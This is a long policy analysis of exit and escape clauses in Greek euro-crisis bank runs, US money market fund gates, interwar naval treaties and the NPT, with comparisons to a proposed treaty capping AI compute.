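Deposits in Greek banks peaked at €237.4 billion in September 2009, according to Bank of Greece figures in To Vima's *BoG bank deposits slowly climbing back to historic high in 2009*. Between June 2009 and June 2012, the banks lost about €88 billion, or a third of their deposits. The recession explains some of the loss, because people who lost their incomes lived on their savings.

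Demand for cash is a better sign of fear. Bank of Greece's *The Chronicle of the Great Crisis* (2014) gives the value of the euro notes it had put into circulation:

| Month | Notes in circulation (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| January 2010 | 19.9 |
| June 2010 | 27.8 |
| December 2010 | 29.7 |
| October 2011 | 40.3 |
| June 2012 | 45.4 |
| December 2012 | 38.0 |
| December 2013 | 35.5 |

Demand for cash came in bursts, with withdrawals exceeding €1 billion in each of 11 weeks. The largest weekly withdrawal, €3 billion, came just before the repeat election of June 2012. The second largest came in March 2010, when rumours spread that Greece would default on the 25th of that month. Savers had no treaty threshold to watch, so they reacted to elections, rumours and deadlines in the rescue talks.

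Other savers sent their money abroad. When someone transferred €10,000 from Athens to Frankfurt, the Athens bank's balance at the Bank of Greece fell by €10,000 and the Frankfurt bank's balance at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, rose by the same amount. TARGET2, the payment system that then linked the euro area's central banks, recorded a €10,000 debt from the Bank of Greece to the ECB and an equal Bundesbank claim on the ECB. Unlike the running balance between the Czech and Slovak central banks, the Bank of Greece's debt had no cap or settlement date. The Bundesbank's claims, which reflected outflows from several countries, reached about €750 billion in August 2012.

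In the standard model of a currency crisis, speculators exhaust the central bank's foreign reserves. A euro member had no such stock to exhaust, but its commercial banks could still run out of money. When a depositor moves money abroad, a bank in Athens needs a balance at the Bank of Greece to make the transfer, and once it has lost enough deposits it has to borrow that balance against collateral. In Greece, the limit on this lending was the one that mattered. *Speculative Eurozone Attacks and Departure Strategies* argues that TARGET2, the euro area's payment system, doesn't protect a member from a speculative attack, because suspicion of an exit drains central bank money from the weaker countries.

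### The ECB's promise of 2012

By the summer of 2012, investors also feared that Spain and Italy might leave the euro, so they charged both governments higher interest. This made an exit more plausible, as in Obstfeld's model of government debt.

On 26 July, the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September, the ECB announced the terms of Outright Monetary Transactions. Under this programme, the ECB would buy a government's bonds with one to three years left to run, with no limit set in advance, if the government accepted a rescue programme with conditions. Investors who believed this had less reason to fear that Spain or Italy would be unable to borrow, and so less reason to sell their bonds. The ECB has never bought a bond under the programme.

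Spanish and Italian borrowing costs fell sharply in the following months. The ECB had bought nothing under the programme, so any part of the fall that the promise caused must have come from changed expectations. The Bundesbank's claims also peaked in August and fell to about €510 billion by the end of 2013. The timing is consistent with the promise having helped, but European governments had also agreed in June to create a common banking supervisor, which gave investors another reason for confidence.

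Draghi's promise explains much less about Greece. In July 2012, €3.3 billion in notes came back to the Bank of Greece, the largest monthly return in its figures for 2007 to 2013. Draghi spoke only a few days before the month ended, so the more likely cause is the election of 17 June, after which parties that supported the rescue programme formed a government. Greece also could not use the new programme, because a country already under a rescue had to be regaining access to the bond market first.

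The promise may have helped the recovery continue, since notes kept returning every month until November. But circulation at the end of 2013 was still about €15 billion higher than before the crisis. Many people seem to have kept extra cash as a precaution after the immediate danger had passed.

### The second run and the bank closure of 2015

Deposit flight resumed in December 2014, when the Greek government called an early presidential election in parliament. Parliament failed to elect a president, and the general election that followed in January brought in a government opposed to the terms of the rescue. About €12 billion left the banks that month, according to Proto Thema's *‘Bank …walk’* (2015), which cites the Bank of Greece. The ECB's promise to buy bonds was still in force, but it did not address Greek savers' fear that their deposits might become drachmas.

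The New Bagehot Project's *Greece*, a Yale case study, puts the deposit outflow from December to 28 June at €47.6 billion, or 27.5% of the total. National Bank of Greece's *Private sector's pre-emptive actions limit the damage from capital controls* (2015) gives a lower figure of about €41 billion since November, perhaps because it counts only households and firms. Firms withdrew 39% of their deposits, compared with 24% for households.

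In February 2015, the ECB stopped accepting Greek government bonds as collateral for its ordinary loans at 0.05% interest. Greek banks turned to emergency liquidity assistance at 1.55%. The Bank of Greece made these loans, but the ECB controlled the total, which reached €87 billion by the end of June. The ECB's annual report for that year calls this lending a "lifeline" and adds that decisions with far-reaching implications for the euro area belonged to the political authorities.

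On 27 June, the euro area's finance ministers refused to extend the rescue programme. The next day, the ECB refused to raise the limit on emergency loans, and the Greek government closed the banks. It limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day per card and restricted payments abroad, while card payments within Greece continued. People still took out €2.8 billion during the three-week closure.

Firms and households took precautions that emptied the banks and hastened their closure, but those who had prepared suffered less from it. The National Bank of Greece estimates that firms increased their imports of materials by 11.7% in the first half of the year to avoid shortages, and households had cash at home.

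Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum on 5 July. A week later, the government agreed anyway to a new programme of up to €86 billion in loans, and the banks reopened on 20 July. Deposits stabilised by the end of the year, but the last capital controls remained until September 2019. The controls worked much like an escape clause, since they let Greece suspend the free movement of capital, a basic rule of membership, and remain a member.

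### Did the fear of a run keep Greece in the euro?

Greece stayed in the euro, as Eichengreen had predicted, but his argument about preparation explains only part of the outcome. The bank run came even though parliament never debated a law to leave. By July, the banks had closed and much of the damage was already done, which is close to the situation Krugman had described. If fear of a run had been the only deterrent, leaving should then have become more attractive.

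A new currency would still have needed notes, software and a law, with the banks shut in the meantime. Staying in the euro also brought Greece money. Zettelmeyer (2018) compares Greece with Argentina, which abandoned its fixed link to the dollar after struggling to keep its access to foreign finance, and concludes that the availability of external financing explains why Greece stayed and Argentina didn't. The events of 2015 support this conclusion, since Greece's banks closed when the ECB refused more emergency lending and reopened after the agreement on new loans.

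One advantage of leaving out an exit clause was that Greek savers couldn't watch their country approach a published threshold, such as the Czech–Slovak one of 5% of deposits. They still feared exit, because everyone knew that a desperate government could break the treaty or be pushed out by its partners. In July 2015, Germany's finance ministry proposed a five-year "time-out" from the euro for Greece, which no treaty provided for.

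Finke suggests omitting the withdrawal clause from an AI treaty once every capable state has joined. This has the same weakness, because firms would still have to guess whether a government might withdraw. They might react less than Greek savers did, because a reserve data centre costs far more than a bank transfer.

### What a backstop needs

A backstop is someone else's promise to replace what frightened people withdraw. It has to make exit seem almost impossible, because in the savers' calculation above even a 1% chance of exit justifies moving the money. The ECB's emergency loans to Greece couldn't do this because they had a ceiling that the ECB could refuse to raise, and they depended on negotiations that were visibly failing.

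The bond-buying promise was stronger because the ECB can create as many euros as it needs and had set no limit on its purchases in advance. It still needed legal authority to act. German plaintiffs challenged the programme, and the EU's court upheld it only in June 2015. Investors also had to believe that the ECB would lose more from a break-up than from buying the bonds. This was easier to believe of Italy and Spain, whose departure might have ended the euro, than of Greece.

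The conditions are the most difficult part to design. A government can borrow recklessly at its partners' expense if a central bank promises unlimited help with no conditions. But if the help depends on a rescue programme, it is only as credible as the government's willingness to accept one. Spain and Italy never had to show that willingness under the central bank's 2012 programme, whereas Greek savers watched their government argue with its lenders through the first half of 2015.

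## US money market funds: investors who left before the gate could close

Investors in American money market funds could see both the threshold for limits on withdrawals and how close their fund was to it. Greek savers had no published threshold, and Slovak savers had no official figure showing how close their union was to one. From October 2016 to October 2023, an American rule tied the limits to a single percentage, which each fund published every day. Economists could therefore compare each fund's distance from the threshold with how much money investors withdrew from the fund during the rush for cash in March 2020. The rule is domestic, but it allows much better measurement of behaviour near a numerical trigger than the currency cases do.

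### A fund that could stop withdrawals below 30%

A money market fund pools investors' cash and lends it for short periods to governments, banks and companies. Investors can withdraw on demand, so they treat their shares almost like a bank balance. Government funds hold mostly government debt, while prime funds lend mainly to banks and companies, whose short-term debt is hard to sell before it matures.

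In September 2008, a prime fund that had lent to the failed bank Lehman Brothers could no longer pay investors the usual $1 a share, and investors pulled money out of prime funds generally. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the funds, responded in two steps. From 2010, it required them to hold at least 30% of their assets in weekly liquid assets, meaning cash, certain government debt and anything else that turns into cash within a week. Then SEC's *Money Market Fund Reform; Amendments to Form PF* (2014) gave the boards of prime funds new powers to restrict withdrawals, which took effect in 2016:

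| Weekly liquid assets | Restriction on withdrawals |
|---|---|
| 30% or more | None |
| Below 30% | The board may charge a fee of up to 2%, or stop withdrawals for up to 10 business days in any 90 |
| Below 10% | A 1% fee applies unless the board decides otherwise |

A gate is a temporary stop on withdrawals. It works like an escape clause, because the fund suspends its promise to pay on demand and resumes it later. The 30% trigger was discretionary, and the 10% trigger was close to automatic.

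The SEC hoped that a pause would calm investors in a panic. Its first proposal had a 15% trigger, a required 2% fee and gates of up to 30 days, according to IAS Plus' *SEC adopts money market fund reforms*. SIFMA's *SEC Meets on Money Market Fund Reform* reports that SEC Chair Mary Jo White presented the final rule's higher threshold and greater discretion for boards as ways to reduce "pre-emptive run risk". Two of the five commissioners voted against the rule. Commissioner Kara Stein warned that investors would rush to leave as a gate became more likely, and that a run on one fund could spread to others.

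### Why a gate can start a run

*Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (Cipriani, Martin and colleagues, 2014) shows that the mere possibility of a stop on withdrawals can cause a run that would not otherwise happen. Economists had long seen such stops as a cure for bank runs, because a bank that stops paying doesn't have to sell its investments at low prices.

This example puts invented numbers into their model. Suppose 100 investors put $1 each into a fund. Twenty will need their money on Monday, 40 on Tuesday and 40 on Friday, but the last 80 won't know which day is theirs until Tuesday. The fund keeps $60 in cash and invests $40 until Friday. On Monday, 40% of the investors learn that the investment has become risky. On Tuesday, they will learn whether each dollar invested will pay $1.10 or $0.90 on Friday. If the fund sells early, it gets $0.80 per dollar invested.

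Suppose Tuesday's news is bad. The 40 investors who need money that day ask for it, and so do 16 informed investors who could have waited until Friday. The fund has $40 in cash but owes $56 in withdrawals.

- **Without a gate**, it sells half of its investment for $16 and pays all 56 investors in full. The 24 who remain get 75 cents each on Friday. Informed investors lose nothing by waiting for Tuesday's news, so they have no reason to leave on Monday.
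- **With a gate**, the fund pays 40 of the 56 and stops. The other 16 have to wait until Friday, when everyone still in the fund gets 90 cents.

An informed investor who waits until Tuesday now has a two-in-seven chance of not being paid that day if the news is bad, while anyone who withdraws on Monday still gets the full dollar. If late money is also worth 10% less to someone who needed it on Tuesday, informed investors with the attitude to risk assumed in the model withdraw on Monday whenever they think the chance of good news is below about 49%.

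The fund can't solve this by promising never to use the gate, because the informed investors know on Monday that the board would break the promise. On Tuesday, the gate raises the payment to the 24 uninformed investors from 75 cents to 90, so a board that cares equally about all its investors would use it. Cipriani and colleagues prove a similar result for fees. Even a small fee can start an early run if the news is bad enough.

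The Investment Company Institute (ICI), the funds' trade association, doubted that this would happen outside a model. ICI's *“Preemptive Runs” and Money Market Fund Gates and Fees* called the argument an interesting theoretical insight.

### What investors did in March 2020

*Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) covers 34 prime funds for institutional investors, such as companies, from 6 February to 20 March 2020. Heavy withdrawals began on 9 March as fear of the pandemic grew. Within two weeks, investors took out $96 billion, about 30% of the funds' assets.

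The economists compared each fund's daily flows with its ratio of weekly liquid assets to total assets two days earlier, the latest figure investors could see. In the month before 9 March, this ratio made no measurable difference to flows. During the run, the average fund lost 2.7% of its assets a day, and a ratio one percentage point lower went with an extra daily outflow of about 0.14% of the fund's assets. For a fund of $9 billion, roughly the average size, a ratio of 35% instead of 45% meant losing about $125 million more each day.

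Li and colleagues also found that outflows became more sensitive to the ratio as it approached 30%:

| Weekly liquid assets | Extra daily outflow for each point less, compared with normal times |
|---|---|
| Above 50% | 0.23% of assets |
| 40% to 50% | 0.27% |
| 40% or below | 0.31% |

These estimates are less reliable than the overall one because they come from a separate equation that gives all three groups the same baseline. Taken literally, that equation implies that a fund's daily outflow would suddenly fall by 1.7 percentage points when its ratio dropped to 40%, which makes little sense. The evidence that funds with lower ratios had larger outflows is stronger than the evidence on how steeply outflows rose near the threshold.

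Investors might have left these funds because they feared the funds would run out of cash, with or without a gate. Li and colleagues first test this using daily liquid assets, the share of its assets a fund could turn into cash within a day. Funds published this figure too, but the gate depended only on the weekly one. Investors worried about cash should have watched the daily figure at least as closely, but it had no significant effect on outflows.

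Second, prime funds lost a similar share of their assets in the run of 2008, when no such gates existed. Each percentage point less in weekly liquid assets then came with an extra outflow of only 0.02%, and this extra outflow was no larger for funds with low ratios. This comparison is weaker because the ratio did not officially exist in 2008, so the economists had to estimate it from weekly data, and rough estimates tend to hide a real relationship. Investors in 2008 also had no daily figure to follow, so the gates may not explain the whole difference.

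The weekly ratio still had an effect after Li and colleagues controlled for changes in share prices, risky holdings, investor sophistication and whether a bank sponsored the fund. They also quote the asset manager BlackRock, which told clients that the ratio had become an "amber flashing light" for investors.

Only one fund fell below the threshold, to 27%. It imposed neither a fee nor a gate, but investors kept leaving, and in July it decided to close. No other fund imposed a fee or gate either, so investors were reacting only to the possibility of one.

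### How much of the run the rule explains

The estimates compare funds, so they can't show how large the run would have been without the rule. The run of 2008 suggests that much of it would have happened anyway. The SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) lists other causes, including fear of a recession, general worries about the funds' liquidity and investors' need for cash. Some funds with high ratios also had large withdrawals. Government funds took in $838 billion in March 2020, which fits a general flight to safety.

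Different kinds of prime fund also lost very different shares of their assets. Funds for individuals lost about 11% in the last three weeks of March. Institutional funds open to the public lost 30%, while those that asset managers offered only privately, often to their own affiliates, lost about 6%. These gaps probably have more to do with who the investors were than with a threshold, which doesn't explain them on its own.

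The SEC nevertheless concluded that the threshold had given investors a reason to leave. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), the President's Working Group, a body of senior financial officials, reached the same conclusion in a report. Many fund companies agreed, although it suited them to blame the rule instead of their own portfolios. Most likely, the pandemic started the run, and the rule made it worse and directed it towards funds closer to the 30% threshold.

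### Managers protected the ratio instead of using the cash

Funds hold liquid assets to pay investors who leave. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that funds were free to use these assets in March 2020 and generally had plenty. But every dollar a manager used lowered the fund's published ratio and brought it closer to the threshold.

Before the run, the average fund in Li and colleagues' sample held 42% of its assets in weekly liquid form. If it had paid withdrawals of 30% entirely from these, liquid assets would have fallen to roughly 18% of what remained. The average during the run was still 42%. Managers sold longer-term debt in a market that had almost no buyers, and Li and colleagues estimate that funds kept about 60 cents of each dollar of maturing debt as liquid assets. The sales added to the strain on the market where banks and companies borrow.

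A ratio of 18% would have been well below the 30% trigger but above the 15% the SEC first proposed. Because the SEC raised the threshold, the average fund could not use much of its cash without falling below it.

The Federal Reserve ended the run by lending to banks so that they could buy assets from the funds. It announced the scheme on 18 March, but investors withdrew another 11% before lending began on 23 March. Unlike the European Central Bank's 2012 promise, the announcement alone did not stop the run, perhaps because the scheme at first excluded certificates of deposit, a type of bank debt that prime funds commonly held. Once lending began, money returned fastest to the funds with the lowest ratios. Similar dollar funds based outside the United States, which could not use the scheme, recovered about a week later.

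### What the SEC put in place of the gates

In 2023, the SEC abolished the temporary gates and ended the link between fees and weekly liquid assets. A fund may still stop withdrawals permanently when it is closing down, under certain conditions. The new rules are:

- Funds must hold at least 50% of their assets in weekly liquid form and 25% in daily liquid form, up from 30% and 10%.
- Institutional prime funds must charge a fee when net withdrawals in a day exceed 5% of assets. SEC's *Statement on the Adoption of Money Market Fund Reforms* adds that the cost of meeting the withdrawals must be more than trivial.
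- The board of any prime fund may charge a fee whenever it decides that this is in the fund's interest.

Some fund companies wanted boards to keep the power to impose a gate, but without a numerical threshold. The SEC refused because investors who feared a gate would still have reason to leave early and would know even less about when it might come.

The new compulsory fee has a numerical trigger based on withdrawals, which the SEC considers harder to predict. An investor who sees a weekly ratio of 33% today can guess that it may fall below 30% tomorrow. Today's withdrawals are a poorer guide to tomorrow's, because withdrawals depend on separate decisions by many investors.

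This is an improvement, but the trigger still counts the investors' own withdrawals. Anyone who expects a rush tomorrow can avoid the fee by leaving today, and Cipriani and colleagues' result for fees suggests that some would. The SEC argues that investors fear gates much more than fees. That is plausible, since a fee takes a small part of a company's cash, while a gate could leave it unable to pay its staff.

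### How this differs from an AI agreement

Investors could withdraw from these funds quickly and cheaply, but building a reserve data centre takes a lot of time and money. A developer would therefore need to be much more confident that a compute cap was about to end before it started building.

The funds also had many investors, who saw a new ratio every day and had no way to agree with one another to stay. An AI agreement would mainly affect a few governments and large firms. They could negotiate, but a single firm's preparations could also alarm the rest in a way that one investor's withdrawal would not.

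The 30% trigger also differs from the exit triggers in most of the AI drafts because it allowed a fund to restrict withdrawals, whereas those triggers would lift a restriction. An investor who waited too long could lose access to the money, while a firm that waited for a cap to end could still train its model, though perhaps later than its rivals. The closest parallel is the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, because a developer who expected a pause would have the same reason to hurry as these investors did.

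## Naval limits between the wars: clauses that raised the ceiling when outsiders built

Between 1922 and 1936, the leading naval powers signed three treaties that put numerical limits on warships, at a time when ships and guns were quickly growing in size. Some clauses let the limits rise if a state outside the agreement built more or larger ships, or refused to accept the same restriction. Governments used these clauses in 1936, 1937 and 1938. A navy that wanted to be ready for a higher limit had to plan its ships years ahead, whereas the savers and investors in the earlier cases could move their money in a day.

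### The Washington Treaty and its end date

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Treaty on 6 February 1922. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limits the total tonnage of each navy's aircraft carriers and capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers):

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
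|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons, measured ready for sea but without fuel, or carry guns with a bore wider than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building one until November 1931. Smaller warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit how many of them, including large cruisers, a navy could build.

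The negotiators expected technology to change, so the treaty required the United States to call a conference on those changes eight years after it took effect. A party that thought new circumstances had affected its security could also demand a conference. But in peacetime, no party could change the limits without the agreement of all the others.

Article XXIII, however, let any party end the treaty for all five by giving notice, so it was not a withdrawal clause in the usual sense. The treaty could end on 31 December 1936 at the earliest, and only if a party gave notice at least two years before. Otherwise, it would continue until two years after the first notice.

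Secondary accounts disagree about when Japan gave notice. Under the treaty, the date of notice was the day the US government received it, and Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, announced on 29 December 1934 that it had arrived that day. Newspapers probably caused some of the confusion. Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) had reported the decision in Tokyo by 20 December, and Papers Past's *Naval Treaty Denounced* describes the ambassador handing over the note on the 29th but dates the denunciation to the 31st.

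Japan gave notice two days before the deadline, but missing it would have made little difference. Notice on 29 January 1935 would have ended the treaty on 29 January 1937, four weeks later than it did end.

Japan objected to the ratios, which allowed it 60% of the American tonnage. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, a note delivered with the notice, explained that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly and that none had agreed. They did not need to give notice to protect themselves, since Japan's would release them on the same day. This avoided the race to give notice that could develop under some of the AI drafts. But Britain and the United States, which did not object to the limits themselves, also lost them and had to negotiate new ones.

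### The escalator clause of 1930

In Part III of the London Treaty of 1930 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*), the United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept these limits, so the other three needed protection against building by France, Italy or any other country.

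Article 21, the "escalator clause", provided it in these steps:

1. A party decides that new construction by a state outside Part III has materially affected its security.
2. It tells the other two how much it will exceed its limits, in which categories of ship, and why.
3. It may then go ahead, without waiting or asking for approval.
4. The other two may make a proportionate increase in the same categories.

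This was an escape clause with a discretionary trigger. Once one party used it, all three could exceed their limits.

Britain used the clause in July 1936. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), it announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its 150,000-ton limit, an increase of about 27%. The United States had the same limit and could also keep an extra 40,000 tons. Japan's limit was 105,500 tons, so the same percentage increase would be about 28,000 tons. The Americans followed "very reluctantly", and Japan announced that it would keep surplus destroyers and submarines.

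The submarines were a problem because Article 21 let Japan match an increase in destroyers only with destroyers. In December, American officials told the Japanese embassy that Japan could keep its extra submarines if it invoked the clause itself. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records a statement accepting Japan as the "sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines.

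By then, the parties had largely stopped applying the clause's condition, and the wording of a trigger makes little difference if no party disputes a claim under it. On 17 December, the First Lord of the Admiralty, Sir Samuel Hoare, told Parliament that Britain would use Article 21 to keep five over-age cruisers. He cited the "deterioration of the general international situation" rather than new construction by an outsider (Hansard, 1936). Japan gave a similarly general reason for keeping its submarines. The United States objected to neither claim, and Hoare expected Japan to accept the British plan.

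The Americans still wanted Britain to invoke the clause formally. Britain proposed to settle the destroyer question by friendly negotiation, but Hull replied in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* that Article 21 would be preferable, and he reserved the American right to a proportionate increase. An informal understanding would have left that right less certain.

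The timing explains why nobody objected much. Each navy had to be within its limits on 31 December 1936, the day they expired. A cruiser that Britain scrapped in December would have been legal again on 1 January. *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* (Davis, 1936) reports that in February Britain still planned to scrap every cruiser above its limit by the end of the year. An obligation to destroy something is weakest when it falls due just before the agreement ends, because the loss is permanent and the restriction is about to expire.

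### A gun limit that an outsider could raise

The United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty on 25 March 1936. Japan had walked out of the negotiations, and Italy did not sign. The text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limits the size and guns of individual ships but not total tonnage. Each party had to announce its building programme every year and give details of each ship at least four months before construction started. The treaty was to last until the end of 1942 and had no withdrawal clause, though a party at war could suspend its obligations.

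The treaty kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships but lowered the limit on their guns from 16 inches to 14. Under Article 4, the gun limit would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers failed to accept the lower figure before the new treaty came into force, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest.

The trigger was automatic, and the outcome depended on states that had not signed. Japan could raise the limit for all the signatories by doing nothing, and would itself remain free to build guns of any size.

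By January 1937, Japan was the only major naval power that had not agreed to the limit on gun size. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, Britain reported that all the others had agreed, with an exception for two Soviet ships. Japan replied that it opposed limiting the size of guns without also limiting the number of ships, Hull (1937) reported on 22 January in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*. The April deadline passed without Japan's agreement, and the limit rose.

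The United States tried again in June, offering in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* to keep to 14-inch guns if the other principal naval powers did the same. The Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937) reports that Tokyo decided to refuse and that Japan had given Britain a similar answer in March.

The condition still made sense for the three signatories. Without it, they could have escaped the 14-inch limit only through another clause, which required an outsider to have authorised, built or acquired a ship above the treaty's limits, and a secretive navy could hide such a ship. But for a year the signatories were designing battleships without knowing which limit would apply.

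### Designing ships before the limit was known

Britain and the United States handled this uncertainty differently. In January 1936, two months before the signing, Britain approved a schedule for ten new battleships, to be started by 1940–41. The first two were *King George V* and *Prince of Wales*. The negotiators had signalled the 14-inch limit in advance, which is why the Admiralty chose guns of that size, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. Shipyards laid both keels on 1 January 1937, the day after the Washington Treaty expired and three months before the deadline for Japan's answer. The ships kept their 14-inch guns when the limit rose.

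The Americans left the choice open for longer. They said in their June 1937 message that they had begun building two battleships but had not yet chosen the guns, so the design had to allow for either 14-inch or 16-inch guns. These ships, the *North Carolina* class, eventually received 16-inch guns but had armour designed to withstand 14-inch shells. The next class, the *South Dakotas*, had 16-inch guns and armour to match, still within 35,000 tons.

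Neither country's preparations met the condition, which depended on whether other governments accepted the limit. The preparations may have indirectly affected Japan's choice, but Japan said it objected to a treaty that did not limit numbers. In this respect the gun clause was safer than the 30% trigger for American money market funds.

Japan was preparing too. On 18 December 1936, Grew (1936), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, reported that foreign naval attachés in Tokyo thought Japan might build battleships as large as 50,000 tons. The British ambassador had told him in confidence of tests with 16- and 18-inch guns. The Washington limits were in force for another two weeks, but they did not prohibit planning a larger ship. Finke is concerned that AI developers would spend the last years of a fixed-term cap preparing to scale up, and these navies did much the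 same.

### Proving that Japan was building above the limit

Article 25 of the 1936 treaty applied if a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the limits on displacement or guns. A party could then depart from those limits if it considered this necessary for its security, after notifying the others of exactly what it intended and why. The parties had to consult and try to keep the departures small. Three months after the first notice, each party was free to exceed the limits until the treaty expired, unless they had agreed otherwise.

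A three-month delay was short compared with the three or four years it took to build a ship. It would matter more under an AI agreement if an outsider could finish a data centre in four months.

Article 21 of the earlier treaty relied on a party's opinion that foreign construction threatened it. Article 25 still let each party judge its own security needs, but only once a particular kind of ship existed or had been authorised. The parties had to establish this about a country that kept its plans secret.

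On 5 February 1938, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about its building plans. Their notes, quoted by ibiblio, mentioned persistent reports of ships above the limits and warned that without explicit assurances the reports "must be deemed to be authentic". Two days later, a member of Parliament asked about Japanese ships of 43,000 tons (Hansard, 1938), while Time gave the figure as 46,000. Japan refused to give details. According to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, it said that a weaker navy could not do without secrecy.

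The American navy wanted to act alone under Article 25 and free itself from the limits on every type of ship. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the London conference, wanted to act with Britain and only for the types the United States planned to build. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records that Davis also thought nobody could certify that Japan had authorised or built such ships. He preferred Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstance and did not require certification.

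Article 26, however, only allowed a party to change its building programme for the current year, and did not lift the 35,000-ton limit. So although the evidence supported invoking Article 26, doing so would not have allowed the Americans to build the ships they wanted.

Hull shared Davis's doubts. On 8 March, in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Hull (1938) admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that the condition in Article 25 had been met. A few days later, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he still considered Article 26 legally safer but agreed to use Article 25 if the others wished. He suggested saying that Japan's refusal to provide information left no choice but to accept the reports. The notes published on 1 April took this approach. *Naval Force* (Wairarapa Times-Age, 1938) summarises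 the British note, in which Britain regards the reports as "substantially correct" because Japan would not deny them.

In effect, the parties moved the burden of proof to Japan. This had some logic because, as Grew had pointed out in 1936, if Japan meant to keep to 14-inch guns, it would benefit from telling the Americans in time to influence their plans. But if Japan was right that a weaker navy needs secrecy, it might have stayed silent even while building within the limits. The parties would then have raised the limits in response to a threat that did not exist.

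They were right, but had underestimated the threat. In November 1937, Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The condition in Article 25 had therefore been met months before Hull wrote that he had no convincing evidence of it. Japan's secrecy delayed the use of the clause and left the parties to negotiate a new limit without knowing what Japan was building.

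### The new limit of 1938

Hull had insisted that the United States would accept no upper limit on the size or guns of its battleships for the rest of the treaty's life. He also warned that it might act alone if the talks dragged on. But on 30 June 1938, as the three months ran out, the United States signed a protocol with Britain and France that set a new limit:

| Period | Largest battleship allowed | Largest gun allowed |
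|---|---|---|
| Washington Treaty, 1922 | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| London Treaty, as signed in 1936 | 35,000 tons | 14 inches, if all five powers accepted |
| From April 1937 | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| From 30 June 1938 | 45,000 tons | 16 inches |

Alfred Duff Cooper, then First Lord of the Admiralty, told Parliament that the new figure was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest the parties could agree on. He added that Britain would not build above 40,000 tons for the present and hoped other European navies would do the same (Hansard, 1938).

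Other countries soon adopted the figure, so a single suspected breach by an outsider raised the limit in four linked agreements. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain on the same day, and UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Anglo-Soviet Agreement of 17 July 1937* (1938) dates the Soviet one to 6 July. Britain and Poland also amended their agreement. Their protocol, published in Dziennik Ustaw, Poland's official gazette, treats the amendments to the other treaties as a change of circumstances in its own right.

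### Did the clauses preserve the agreement?

One view is that the clauses kept the remaining parties in a shared framework. Davis argued this in March 1938, warning that acting alone and in every category would make a future treaty much harder to negotiate. The consultation required by Article 25 seems to have had some effect, since the United States at first refused any limit but later accepted one. Italy, which had stayed out in 1936, acceded to the new protocol in December 1938, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). The parties also kept exchanging information about their ships. The treaty had no withdrawal clause, so without Article 25 an American government alarmed by Japan would probably have had to break the treaty.

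The other view is that the clauses only recorded a failure that had already happened. Japan's shipbuilding worried the Americans most, and no clause could bind Japan. The new limit also constrained the parties very little, because they had chosen the lowest figure that the least willing of them would accept. The next American battleships, the *Iowa* class, displaced 45,000 tons. Germany's participation was also worth less than it seemed. It had declared the *Bismarck* as a 35,000-ton ship, but the ship displaced well over 40,000 tons and was under construction long before the limit rose.

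The evidence fits the first view best for Britain and the United States, but they had little reason to fear each other. A commentary from April 1938, quoted in the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Naval Expansion* (1938), argued that larger American battleships gave Britain "no sort of reason for following suit", because war between the two countries had long been inconceivable. Britain could therefore limit itself to 40,000 tons while the United States built to 45,000. If the parties had been rivals, their right to match any increase might have turned one country's response to Japan into a race between all of them.

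There was little time to see which would happen. Britain and France went to war with Germany 14 months after the protocol, and Britain never finished the two 40,000-ton battleships in its 1938 programme.

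## Nuclear treaties: withdrawal on notice and the return of sanctions

The London naval treaties let members raise their limits when outsiders built too much or refused to sign. Most nuclear treaties don't allow such adjustments, so a member that feels threatened can only leave. The most important, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), has been in force since 1970 and forbids every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China from acquiring nuclear weapons. North Korea has used the treaty's withdrawal clause, and members of Iran's parliament want Iran to do the same.

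Under the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions, but they would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

### Article X, phrase by phrase

The NPT's withdrawal clause is Article X. The UN's disarmament office publishes the text as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Each phrase adds a requirement or settles who applies it:

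| Wording | What it means |
|---|---|
| "if it decides" | The departing state is the judge, and nobody else has to agree |
| "extraordinary events" | An ordinary change of policy is not enough |
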